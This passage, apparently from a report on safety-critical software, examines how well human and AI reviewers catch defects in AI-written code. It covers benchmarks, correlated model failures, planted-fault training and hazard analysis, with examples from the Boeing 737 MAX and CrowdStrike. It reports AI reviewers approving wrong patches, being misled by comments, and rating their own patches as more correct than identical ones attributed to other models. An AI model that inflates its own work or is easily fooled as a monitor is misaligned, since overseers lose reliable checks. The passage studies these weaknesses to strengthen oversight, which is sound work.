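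Yu, Liu and Zhang tried to narrow down why approval of AI-written pull requests rose. Approval of human-written pull requests showed no trend over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. A reviewer's experience predicted approval, while the calendar date barely did, which is some evidence against the idea that the models simply got better. But a reviewer's experience increases as time passes, so seven months of data can't cleanly separate the two. The weak link with date also doesn't rule out that reviewers got better code because they learned to ask for it.

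Comments did not become vaguer as reviewers tired, although the researchers had expected them to. This is weak evidence against complacency, because a reviewer who approves a change with little scrutiny may leave no comment to analyse.

Counting the defects found after approval would settle this, but the dataset doesn't include them. Without that evidence, "rubber-stamping" is too strong a description. Approvals rose by only about six per 100 reviews, and even at the end most reviews didn't approve the change. A team that saw the same rise in its own brake-controller reviews should still want to know the cause, since an extra approval might mean that a sound change was approved sooner or that a defect was missed and could reach vehicles on the road.

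### Why rare defects are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered pictures for tools, much as an airport screener searches bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

People who rarely find anything seem to give up each search sooner and to demand stronger evidence before they say "yes". Demanding stronger evidence makes sense for a screener who wants to be right as often as possible. Suppose a vague shape is five times as likely to appear in a picture of a bag with a weapon as in one without. If half of all bags contain weapons, the shape means an 83% chance of a weapon, and the screener should say "yes". If one bag in 100 does, the chance is about 5%, and the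 screener should say "no". But being right as often as possible counts both kinds of mistake equally, and letting a weapon onto an aircraft is much worse than delaying a passenger.

If a code reviewer has found a good reason for nearly every odd condition so far, they will tend to assume that the next one has a good reason too.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous. The students knew what share of the pictures were cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. Taking the majority opinion of seven students raised the share missed, because a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the students make.

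A second reviewer helps in code review because a single objection can usually stop a change. If two reviewers each miss 51% of defects and their misses are unrelated, about 26% of defects will get past both. But two reviewers who see the same long run of sound changes are likely to relax in the same way, and then the second will catch fewer extra defects than this calculation suggests.

All of this evidence comes from images. None of the code experiments described in this section varied how common the defects were, so applying the prevalence effect to code review is an inference. The effect might be weaker for code, because a reviewer works through the logic for minutes instead of glancing at a picture. It might equally be stronger, because a reviewer may not know what the defect looks like, while a screener knows roughly what a knife looks like.

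If the effect carries over, reviewers catch a smaller share of defects in practice than in laboratory studies. In *Looks Fine to Me*, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed visibly. Few reviewers of mature brake software see faults that often.

It would also mean that reviewers catch a smaller share of serious defects as AI gets better, though the software would still become much safer. Suppose 100 in every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect and reviewers miss 40% of them, so 40 get through. If better AI cuts the number of defective changes to 10 and reviewers now miss 60%, only 6 get through. But a manager who assumes that reviewers still catch 60% will expect 4, underestimating the danger by a third.

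### Pull requests with no recorded review

People can't find defects in changes they don't review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars, a rough sign of popularity. It found no recorded review for 61% of them. Only AI agents had reviewed another 23%, and people had taken some visible part in reviewing the remaining 16%.

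These numbers may understate how much review took place. GitHub's records don't show whether a maintainer read a change before merging it without comment, so Duma and colleagues had to count such changes as unreviewed. They also compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the projects that had both. People visibly took part in 30.1% of the agent-written pull requests and 30.8% of the human-written ones, so the lack of visible review wasn't specific to AI-written code. The 14% that Agarwal and colleagues reported for early 2026 isn't directly comparable, because it covers only merged pull requests.

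Human reviewers' behavior differed more. On agent-written changes, 26% of human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a formatting error, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. Of the changes that were reviewed, 8% of agent-written ones and 25% of human-written ones had only human reviewers. A manager who measures oversight by counting human comments will therefore count many instructions to AI tools as scrutiny of the code.

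Public projects with 100 stars range from toys to essential infrastructure. The data contain no evidence that many of them control dangerous machines, so a carmaker would need to check its own records.

### What raises detection

Testing cases that the supplied example left out is the most promising method in these experiments, because the people who found silent defects mostly did so that way. One participant noticed that the example for the class tags never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried mixing them, and saw the function fail. A reviewer can do the same for any requirement by listing the behavior it specifies, crossing off what the existing tests cover, and testing the rest. For an infusion pump, that might mean entering a rate exactly at the limit, then one step above it. The experiments did not randomly assign participants to run such tests, so some of the benefit may come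 from the skill of the people who thought of them. Even so, a safety team would be foolish not to give its reviewers a way to run the code.

Telling reviewers what to look for has better experimental support. In 2022, Larissa Braz and colleagues asked 150 people to review code that contained a security hole. Asking them to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find it. Adding a checklist brought no significant further improvement, even when it was tailored to the change. The lesson probably carries over to dosing errors, though they differ from security holes. If the author of a change to pump software must name the hazard, such as "could deliver more than the limit", the reviewer knows what to look for. Fagan's inspections also used checklists, but we can't tell from their success how much the checklists contributed.

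Stating the expected behaviour before reading the code is promising, but the evidence for it is only indirect. The five participants who exposed a defect without noticing it might have seen it if they had first written down "the total should be zero". In the eye-tracking study, seven reviewers treated the prompt in the label as a requirement and went back and forth between it and the code to check whether they matched. Khojah and colleagues recommend keeping prompts available for this purpose, though a prompt can be as wrong as the code generated from it. Reading the tests first is a similar approach, since tests state what the code should do. Davide Spadini and colleagues tried this in 2019 and found that developers caught more defects in the tests but no more in the main code.

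Smaller changes are easier to read, and many teams insist on them. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) compared reviews of whole changes with reviews of the same changes split into logical parts. Reviewers of the split changes reported fewer false problems but found no more real defects. Simplifying the code seems more likely to help than splitting the change, because reviewers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Developers can have an agent simplify a complex function before a person reviews it.

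If reviewers become less attentive when faults are rare, a team can plant known faults in the code they review. Epping and colleagues tried the equivalent on a commercial platform where people compete to label medical images. Their 290 participants sorted a main set of blood cells, 20% of which were cancerous. They also saw images with known answers, mixed in with the main set, and got immediate feedback on those. When 20% of the feedback images were also cancerous, participants missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells in the main set and wrongly flagged about 10 to 15% of the healthy ones. When half of the feedback images were cancerous, participants missed fewer cancerous cells and wrongly flagged more healthy ones, although the main set was the same.

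Airports do something similar by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. In code review, a team could add a fault to a copy of a real change, send it to the usual reviewer, and reveal the fault as soon as the review is finished. *Looks Fine to Me* provides some evidence that this kind of feedback could help. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51% in the next three. They didn't check more often, but they chose better what to check. Practice and the suspicion of further traps may explain part of the rise, though that suspicion is probably useful in safety reviews.

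Planting faults for reviewers to practice on will lead them to raise more false alarms, which is acceptable for pump software but wastes time on a log viewer. The faults need to resemble dangerous ones, such as a wrong boundary or a missing response to a frozen sensor, because practice on spelling mistakes will teach reviewers to find spelling mistakes. The faulty copy must be stored where the release system can't reach it.

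Planted faults also let a team measure its own reviewers instead of relying on a figure measured in students. If the reviewers catch 24 of 40 planted faults, the best estimate of their catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45 to 74%. The estimate applies only to the kinds of fault the team planted. Distinguishing a 60% catch rate from a 70% one would take several hundred faults. A large carmaker could plant that many in a year, but a small pump manufacturer probably couldn't.

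## How well AI reviewers find defects, and what they add to a person

Human reviewers overlook many defects and need hours to read a long change. An AI reviewer takes minutes and costs a few dollars at most, so many teams could run one on every change. Whether it can replace a human reviewer, or is worth using alongside one, depends on which defects each one misses.

### How an AI reviewer works

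Like a human reviewer, an AI reviewer usually gets the changed lines, the author's description and access to the rest of the project. The simplest kind sends this material to a language model in one request and prints the reply. An agent works in steps, looking up the project's history, opening files, searching for other code that calls the changed function, and sometimes running the program. It then lists its findings, often with the most serious first, and may add a verdict. Yang and colleagues logged the steps of agents built on ten models and found that 75% of the steps were reading and searching, and only 8% were running code.

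An AI reviewer can accept a change that contains a defect or reject a sound one. In a brake controller, a missed defect may kill someone. False alarms waste engineers' time, and they also matter for safety because an engineer who has just investigated several may not look hard at the next alarm. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 changes contain a serious defect, and the AI misses 30% of the defective changes and rejects 6% of the sound ones. It will flag 7 defective changes and about 59 sound ones, so only about one alarm in nine is real.

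False alarms have several causes. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that more elaborate instructions can make a model criticise correct code more often. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) found that when a review takes several rounds, models sometimes keep reporting a defect after the author has fixed it. Developers can tell the tool to drop its weaker findings, but *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that a quicker review is a better one. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) also points out that nobody learns which real defects the tool dropped.

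*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. The AI suggestions they didn't adopt weren't necessarily wrong, since a machine is easier to ignore than a colleague.

### Bugs that people had confirmed

The largest recent test is CRBugBench, which Yang and colleagues published in October 2026. It contains 1,800 review tasks, 1,000 of them from 98 popular GitHub projects and 800 from two proprietary codebases at one large company. Each task is a real pull request that contained a bug. In about half of the public tasks, a human reviewer had pointed out the bug and the author had fixed it before merging. In the rest, the bug was merged, then reported and fixed later.

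The agent received the project as it stood at the time, with restricted internet access and no hint that a bug existed. Three AI judges then decided by majority whether any of its findings described the known bug. The best agent used Claude Opus 5.

| Findings counted | Bugs people found before merging | Bugs people found afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The top one | 48.3% | 36.2% |
| The top three | 71.2% | 55.4% |
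| The top five | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| The top ten | 86.0% | 68.6% |

Averaged over both groups, Opus 5's top five findings included 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, a model five months older. Models released since Opus 5 probably do better. A review by Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97.

These percentages cover only bugs that somebody eventually noticed. A defect that causes a failure once in 5,000 years of running may never produce a bug report, so the benchmark can't show how often agents find the defects that tests are worst at exposing. The benchmark also doesn't measure false alarms.

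Yang and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate which features made a bug harder to find, holding the others constant. Their results are odds ratios, which are easier to understand when applied to a bug that an agent would have a 50% chance of finding.

| If this were different | The chance would become |
| --- | --- |
| The change is much longer (by one standard deviation) | 37% |
| The change mixes more kinds of work, such as code, tests and settings | 44% |
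| The change repairs an earlier bug instead of adding a feature | 34% |
| The bug makes the program awkward to use instead of giving a wrong result | 31% |
| The bug is severe instead of minor | 66% |
| The bug is visible in the changed lines | 72% |

Agents found severe bugs more easily than minor ones, which is good news for safety, although an AI graded the severity and most of the software couldn't hurt anyone. More worryingly, they did worst at finding bugs in repairs. A car maker rushing out a fix for a braking fault has the least time for human review. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent may concentrate on whether the fix works and neglect whether it breaks anything else.

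Agents did much worse on the company's proprietary code than on public code. Yang and colleagues report a drop of up to 25.5%, which almost certainly means percentage points, because the paper gives similar differences in points. If the best agent's score fell that far, it would find about 46% of the bugs. Only 22.8% of bugs in the proprietary tasks were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the public ones, but this accounts for just a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may come from training, since models have probably seen much of the public code and certainly haven't seen the company's. A pump manufacturer's code is also private, so the lower scores are probably a better guide to how an AI reviewer would do there.

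In most failures, the agent found the relevant code but misjudged it. Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, reported something about that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, all the models approved a faulty condition because the comment beside it and the author's description both described the intended behaviour. This is a serious weakness in a reviewer of AI-written code, which often comes with a tidy comment describing the requested behaviour. In the earlier example of the drone that never switches to its backup altitude sensor, the faulty condition sits below a correct comment.

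### Faulty patches that pass their tests

Shen and colleagues tested a harder case in November 2026. They took 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, the web framework, all of which passed the project's tests. They classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and their own checks. Three models from Anthropic's Claude 5.5 family reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before it answers. Each model could read the project and run its own tests, and had to end its review with "pass" or "fail".

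| Model and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost, in cents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opus, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 | 4.4 |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 |
| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 |
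| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 |

Every model caught more wrong patches at higher effort, though Opus gained almost nothing beyond medium. At low effort, Opus approved 18 patches without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. Shen and colleagues calculate that if one in six patches submitted for review were wrong, about one in 11 of those accepted by Opus at high effort would still be wrong.

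The real performance may be better, because many of the "wrong" patches are debatable. For 32 of the 55, the issue may not have required what the failing test checked (see the section on testing). Suppose an issue requires a pump to record every alarm, and the official fix also records how long each alarm lasted. A test that checks the duration will fail a patch that fully resolves the issue. The AI coder that made these judgements found that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only six patches, of which Opus at high effort accepted one. Six patches are far too few to give a reliable rate, and no person confirmed the coder's judgements.

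Across all settings, the models accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they identified the defect that made the patch wrong in their written feedback. A team that approves changes on a "pass" alone would miss those warnings, so somebody should read the findings as well as the verdict.

The models had also memorized many of the official fixes in training, but this didn't help them review patches. At high effort, Opus accepted 57% of wrong patches when it could reproduce the whole official fix from memory, and 31% when it could reproduce only part of it. It may have compared patches with the memorized fix instead of working out what the code did, but issues with well-memorized fixes may also be harder to review.

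The 55% of wrong patches that Opus rejected is not directly comparable with the 71.9% in CRBugBench, so the gap doesn't show that reviewers got worse. The Django patches had all passed their tests, which had already filtered out the easier defects. CRBugBench also uses a different scoring rule, counting a bug as found if any of the top five findings describes it, whatever the reviewer decides about the change. Under a similar rule, Opus at high effort would score 65% on the Django patches, because it named the defect in 22 of the patches it rejected and in 14 that it accepted. The models, the projects and the reliability of the answer key also differed.

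### What happens when a person reads the AI's review

Many teams have an AI reviewer comment first and a person decide afterwards. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, cited earlier for its finding that people focus on the places the AI points to, also measured whether they found more problems. In its experiment, 29 experienced developers completed 72 reviews of short Java and Python programs with planted faults. They worked alone for a third of the reviews and started from a ChatGPT review for another third.

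Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported an average of 11.8 problems, compared with 7.7 for those working alone. The additional problems were mostly minor. Both groups found a median of 50% of the planted faults, which independent developers had rated as the most severe problems. ChatGPT's reviews had already listed an average of 42% of those faults, so the developers who used them added little to what it had found. Starting from a review also saved no time, because developers had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

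In the remaining third of the reviews, the researchers gave developers a list of every planted fault, presented as an AI review. Developers kept nearly all of its findings, so they found nearly everything, though still no faster. This suggests that people found about as much as the AI review gave them. Today's models would list far more than 42%, so the combined result would presumably be better than in 2024, when the study appeared, but that doesn't mean people would be any more likely to catch what the AI missed. Most of the planted faults were problems like duplicated code and misleading comments, so the experiment provides little evidence about faults that cause wrong doses or late braking.

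No newer controlled experiment has repeated this with current models. Zhong and colleagues studied 1.02 million pull requests in 207 GitHub projects as those projects moved from human reviewers to AI ones. In projects that adopted AI agents either gradually or quickly, reviews that an agent started reached a decision sooner than reviews by people alone, but their quality was no better. The study measured quality by the absence of warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description, and not by the number of defects. It measured speed by dividing the days taken by the number of lines changed. Reviews with agents tended to involve larger changes, so they would look faster by this measure even if they took just as long.

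AI reviewers also leave some of a human reviewer's work undone. In *Human-AI Synergy*, over 95% of the agents' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it, while human reviewers also asked questions, discussed testing and shared knowledge of the project.

### Why separate programmers make the same mistakes

A second reviewer is most useful if it misses different defects from the first. The classic evidence on this is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 experiment, discussed in the section on testing, in which separately written programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), students at two universities each wrote a program to decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. They worked from the same specification and didn't communicate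 with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million random inputs.

Later work traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault, especially in difficult geometric calculations. The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem without copying one another.

Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They combined 23 models with three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

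Using several programs still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. If failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on fewer than one, so a safety case that multiplied the individual failure rates together would have understated the vote's failure rate more than a hundredfold.

Different models share somewhat fewer mistakes than repeated attempts by one model. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five programs from different models achieved a little over 40% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Voting among programs from the same model achieved less than 30%.

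These experiments concern writing code rather than reviewing it, but a review can fail in the same way if the author and reviewer misunderstand the requirement alike. Suppose a pump must stop "after ten hours of infusion", and the clinician means ten hours of actual delivery. The author model writes code that counts from when the nurse first presses the button, including any pauses. A reviewer model that reads the phrase the same way will approve the code. Tests written by the code's author have the same problem, as the section on testing described. According to *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a separate agent helps only if it doesn't pick up the misreading from the author's code or explanation.

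*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer working without a specification adds little if it comes from the same model family as the model that wrote the code, because the two have the same blind spots. This prediction is reasonable, but it rests on theory about combining classifiers, and the results of experiments on review are more mixed.

### Whether a model overlooks its own mistakes

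*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote programs for 116 programming-contest problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's, without running them, and returned either the original or a corrected version.

| Author | Reviewer | Wrong programs fixed | Correct programs broken |
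| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |

Claude failed to fix seven of its ten wrong programs, but GPT-5.5 did no better with them, so those problems may have been hard rather than a blind spot for Claude. GPT-5.5 fixed nearly two-thirds of its own mistakes on a second look, so a model doesn't miss everything it got wrong before. Claude reviewed GPT-5.5's programs better than GPT-5.5 did, but Claude was also the stronger programmer. A team that brings in a weaker model for variety may find that the review does more harm than good, as it did in the second row of the table.

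*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of AI reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude, containing 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Claude together found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer rather than from mixing models, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4. Because the errors were planted, the study can't show whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes naturally. The study was also small, and its records of the Claude reviews are incomplete.

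The CRBugBench results don't support mixing models. Yang and colleagues had an agent merge three reviews into one list. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote all three reviews, the share of bugs in the top five findings rose by 3.5 points over a single review. When three different models each wrote one, it rose by 2.5 points. Asking a single reviewer to be more comprehensive raised it by 5.3 points at about the same cost.

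There is better reason to hide who wrote the code from the AI reviewer. According to *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), models rated their own patches as more correct than identical patches attributed to other models. A team can easily avoid this bias by starting the review in a fresh session that contains the requirement and the code but not the conversation that produced the code.

For a brake controller, then, it makes sense to use an AI reviewer from a different developer than the model that wrote the change, provided the reviewer is at least as capable. The evidence doesn't justify treating the two models as independent in a safety case.

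### What a person and an AI miss together

Suppose a person misses 60% of defects, roughly the rate for silent defects in the experiment described in the previous section, and an AI reviewer misses 30%. A defect gets past both only if the AI misses it and the person then misses it too:

share missed by both = share the AI misses × share of those that the person also misses

If an AI reviewer misses 30% of defects, a person usually misses 60%, and their misses are independent, together they miss 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. If the person misses everything the AI misses, the combined miss rate is 30%, and the human review adds nothing to detection. Out of 1,000 defects, 180 would reach the next safeguard in the first case and 300 in the second. The combined miss rate could also fall below 18% if the person is unusually good at finding what the AI misses. For example, an engineer who catches 70% of those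 defects would lower it to 9%.

CRBugBench gives a rough idea of where real reviews fall between these limits. In the public tasks, human reviewers had missed half the bugs and the best agent missed 28%. Both missed about 18%, compared with about 14% if their misses had been independent and 28% if they had overlapped completely. The figure was above 14% because the agent did worse on the bugs that people had missed. The human figure comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the tasks, and the data exclude bugs that nobody ever found, so the true overlap is probably larger.

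Those reviewers hadn't read the agent's comments. In the ChatGPT experiment, people had read the AI's comments, and they seem to have found only about one in seven of the planted faults that the AI left out, although developers working alone found half of all the faults. The one-in-seven estimate is crude because it mixes averages with medians and because the faults the AI left out may have been harder to find. If people did equally badly with an AI that misses 30% of defects, the pair would miss about 26% instead of 18%.

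The order of the reviews therefore matters. The paper on the ChatGPT experiment suggests showing the AI's review only after the person has submitted their own comments. For pump software, an engineer would review the change, record their findings, and only then open the AI's and investigate any new ones. That takes longer than approving a list the AI has written, but developers in the experiment who started from the AI's list didn't finish any sooner.

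## Whether the dangerous changes can be picked out in advance

A team that gives more dangerous changes more review has to decide how dangerous a change is before anyone has read it closely. If it assigns a dangerous change to light review, the expert who might have found the defect never looks for it. Safety engineers make this decision by working out which failures could hurt someone and which changes could cause them. They can also build the system so that fewer changes can cause those failures.

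Suppose all the programs on an infusion pump share a small timing library. One of its functions returns the milliseconds since the pump was switched on, as a 64-bit number. An AI agent, asked to shrink the event log, changes the function to return a 32-bit number. The change is two lines long, its description mentions only the log, and every test passes.

A 32-bit counter reaches 4,294,967,295 milliseconds, or 49.7 days, and then goes back to zero. If the motor's next step is due at 4,294,967,400, the counter never reaches that value, so the motor stops and the patient gets no more of the drug.

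### Hazard analysis

Engineers assign integrity levels by asking how each function could fail and what harm would follow. A drug pump, for example, might deliver the drug too fast, too slowly, at the wrong time or not at all. If the drug is keeping up a patient's blood pressure, a pump that stops without sounding an alarm could kill the patient, while a screen that dims late wouldn't hurt anyone.

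They then look for causes using two methods described in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A fault tree starts with the failure, such as a stopped motor, and works down to the conditions that could produce it. A failure modes and effects analysis starts with one part going wrong, such as the clock returning to zero, and works up to the consequences.

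### Change impact analysis

Hazard analysis rates the pump's functions, so an engineer still has to find out which of them a change can affect. The engineer starts at the changed code and lists the code that calls it, then the code that depends on those callers. For the timing library, the list includes the event log, the screen dimmer, the motor controller and the alarm for a stalled motor.

A change should get the review needed by the most dangerous component that depends on it, so this two-line edit belongs in the top tier with the motor controller. The trace also shows a second problem. The alarm is set to sound when the clock reaches five seconds after the motor's last step. That is later than the missed step was due, so the clock never reaches it either, and the alarm stays silent.

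Tools can find most direct calls. They are less reliable at finding effects that occur when one program passes a value to another in a file or a network message, or when slower code makes something else miss its deadline. If nobody can tell how far a change reaches, the team should assume the worst. The IET post similarly advises initially rating connections to outside systems as medium or high risk when nobody is sure what happens if they fail.

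### Isolation

Almost everything depends on a shared library, so carefully tracing dependencies can put many harmless edits in the top tier. Engineers avoid this by separating critical code from the rest. They might give the motor controller its own processor, or an operating system that reserves memory and processor time for it. The screen program then can't overwrite the controller's memory or stop the motor by getting stuck in a loop.

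ISO 26262 calls this separation freedom from interference, and DO-178C calls it partitioning. Without it, all the software on a shared computer generally has to meet the standard required of the most critical program there. Software that enforces the separation has to meet that standard too.

Separate memory wouldn't have prevented the clock failure, because the motor controller calls the timing library and would run the faulty code in its own protected memory. The manufacturer also needs to give the controller its own copy of the library, which agents working on the log can't edit. A separate chip with its own clock could sound the alarm when the motor misses a step. With these protections, an edit to the other copy could affect only the log and the screen, so a light review would be reasonable.

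### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the 737 MAX's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. It acted when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, Boeing first designed MCAS to act only at higher speeds, in conditions airline flights don't normally meet, and to move the stabiliser by no more than 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, Boeing extended it to lower speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

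Boeing had rated unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two grades below catastrophic. It revisited the rating after the March change. The NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the new version in a simulator and that Boeing kept the rating.

The simulator tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement but not the faulty sensor that might cause it. In both fatal crashes, the false reading also made the captain's control column shake and triggered warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement, but the accident crews had several alarms to interpret at once and didn't respond as expected. Boeing already had some evidence against its assumption. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic.

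The impact analysis was also incomplete. Earlier 737s had the same kind of sensor, and Boeing had already made assumptions about how crews would cope with a false reading. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel of aviation regulators from several countries, found that MCAS made those assumptions invalid in some conditions. Boeing had carried them over without formally checking them. A false reading could now cause MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly, which made an old fault much more dangerous even though the sensor hadn't changed. The panel also found that Boeing hadn't consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS developed.

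Boeing's description of MCAS made the danger harder to identify. In 2013, employees worried that calling it a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact", and agreed to describe it outside the company as an addition to the existing speed trim system. Boeing later told the committee that it had informed regulators of the expanded design many times, and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. But the certification plans still described the earlier version. The DOT Office of Inspector General, which audits the US transport department, concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

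After the crashes, a technical board asked Boeing how its assessments of the whole aircraft related to its assessments of individual systems. Boeing wrote a document explaining how, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

Boeing knew that flight controls mattered but underestimated how much harm this one could do when a sensor failed and the crew was busy. Raising a limit from 0.6 to 2.5 may take only a few keystrokes in code. A team can guard against misjudging the severity of such changes by repeating the hazard analysis whenever a function gets a higher limit, works in more conditions or becomes able to activate repeatedly.

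### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). Airlines cancelled flights and some hospitals postponed operations.

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs partly in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. It reads frequent content updates that describe new kinds of attack. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that a definition added in February specified 21 input fields, but the program supplied only 20. Every test used a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so Falcon never looked up the missing value and nobody noticed the mismatch.

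Four updates of this kind worked in March and April. One of the two released on 19 July put a real condition in field 21. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. An automatic validator had approved the update because it, too, expected 21 inputs.

CrowdStrike (2024) said in an earlier review that it had relied on the March tests, the validator and the previous successful releases. It had not tested each update inside the program that would read it, or released updates to a few machines first. It later added both safeguards and a check that stops the program from reading past the end of its inputs.

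The root cause analysis correctly stresses that such content "is configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver", but the program that reads it runs in the kernel, where one bad memory read can crash the whole computer. CrowdStrike decided how much checking an update needed based on its file type, when it should have considered what the file could make the program do. Review of an infusion pump's configuration file should likewise depend on what the file could make the pump do.

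Careful reading of the July update alone probably wouldn't have caught the defect, because the update matched its definition and the defect had been in the program since February. A reviewer would have had to follow field 21 into the program and count the inputs. Releasing the update to a thousand machines first would have exposed the problem even if no one understood it.

### When the audience changes but the code doesn't

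A nurse's private dose script becomes more dangerous when the rest of the ward starts using it, even though nobody has edited it. The same happens on a larger scale with open-source code. Suppose volunteers maintain a date library for websites and give most changes a quick look, which is reasonable for that audience. If a car maker then uses the library in a computer that passes messages to the brakes, the volunteers may never find out, and their next lightly reviewed change could end up in a car.

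Safety standards make a company that reuses software responsible for checking it. IEC 62304 calls such code SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". For Class B and C devices, the manufacturer must state what it needs the component to do and what hardware and software the component requires, and must check the published list of known bugs. A new version counts as a change to the device, so the manufacturer must reconsider the risks. ISO 26262 similarly lets a car maker qualify an existing component for a particular use.

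In aviation, DO-178C calls for a fresh assessment when a manufacturer modifies existing software, installs it in a different aircraft, moves it to a new processor or compiler, or needs it to meet a higher software level. Ariane 5 shows the risk of moving software to a different vehicle, since the reused function failed only because the new rocket flew differently. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military refuelling tanker, used at least two sensors and could move the stabiliser only once per activation. The 737 MAX lacked these safeguards, so the tanker's record was not good evidence that MCAS would be safe on the new aircraft.

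These rules cover software that goes into the product. They offer much less protection when engineers gradually start using an internal log viewer to decide whether a braking fault is fixed. Twice a year, a team could ask the owner of each light-tier tool who uses it and what decisions they use it for. The team could also block safety-critical software from importing any package that isn't on an approved list, so that developers have to ask before using an unlisted one.

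### What a sorting mistake costs

Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 are dangerous, meaning that a defect in them could kill somebody. The team sends 100 changes for close review, including 18 of the dangerous ones. The other 900, including the remaining two dangerous ones, get light review. Assume that 5% of dangerous changes contain a serious defect, and that close review catches 80% of those defects while light review catches 10%.

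| Tier | Dangerous changes | Expected serious defects | Expected to get past review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close | 18 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Light | 2 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

If every escaped defect does the same harm, the two misplaced changes do half as much expected harm as the other 18 together. If close review caught 90% of defects instead of 80%, the two groups would do equal harm. If it caught more than 90%, most of the remaining harm would come from sorting mistakes, and better expert reviewers couldn't reduce that harm.

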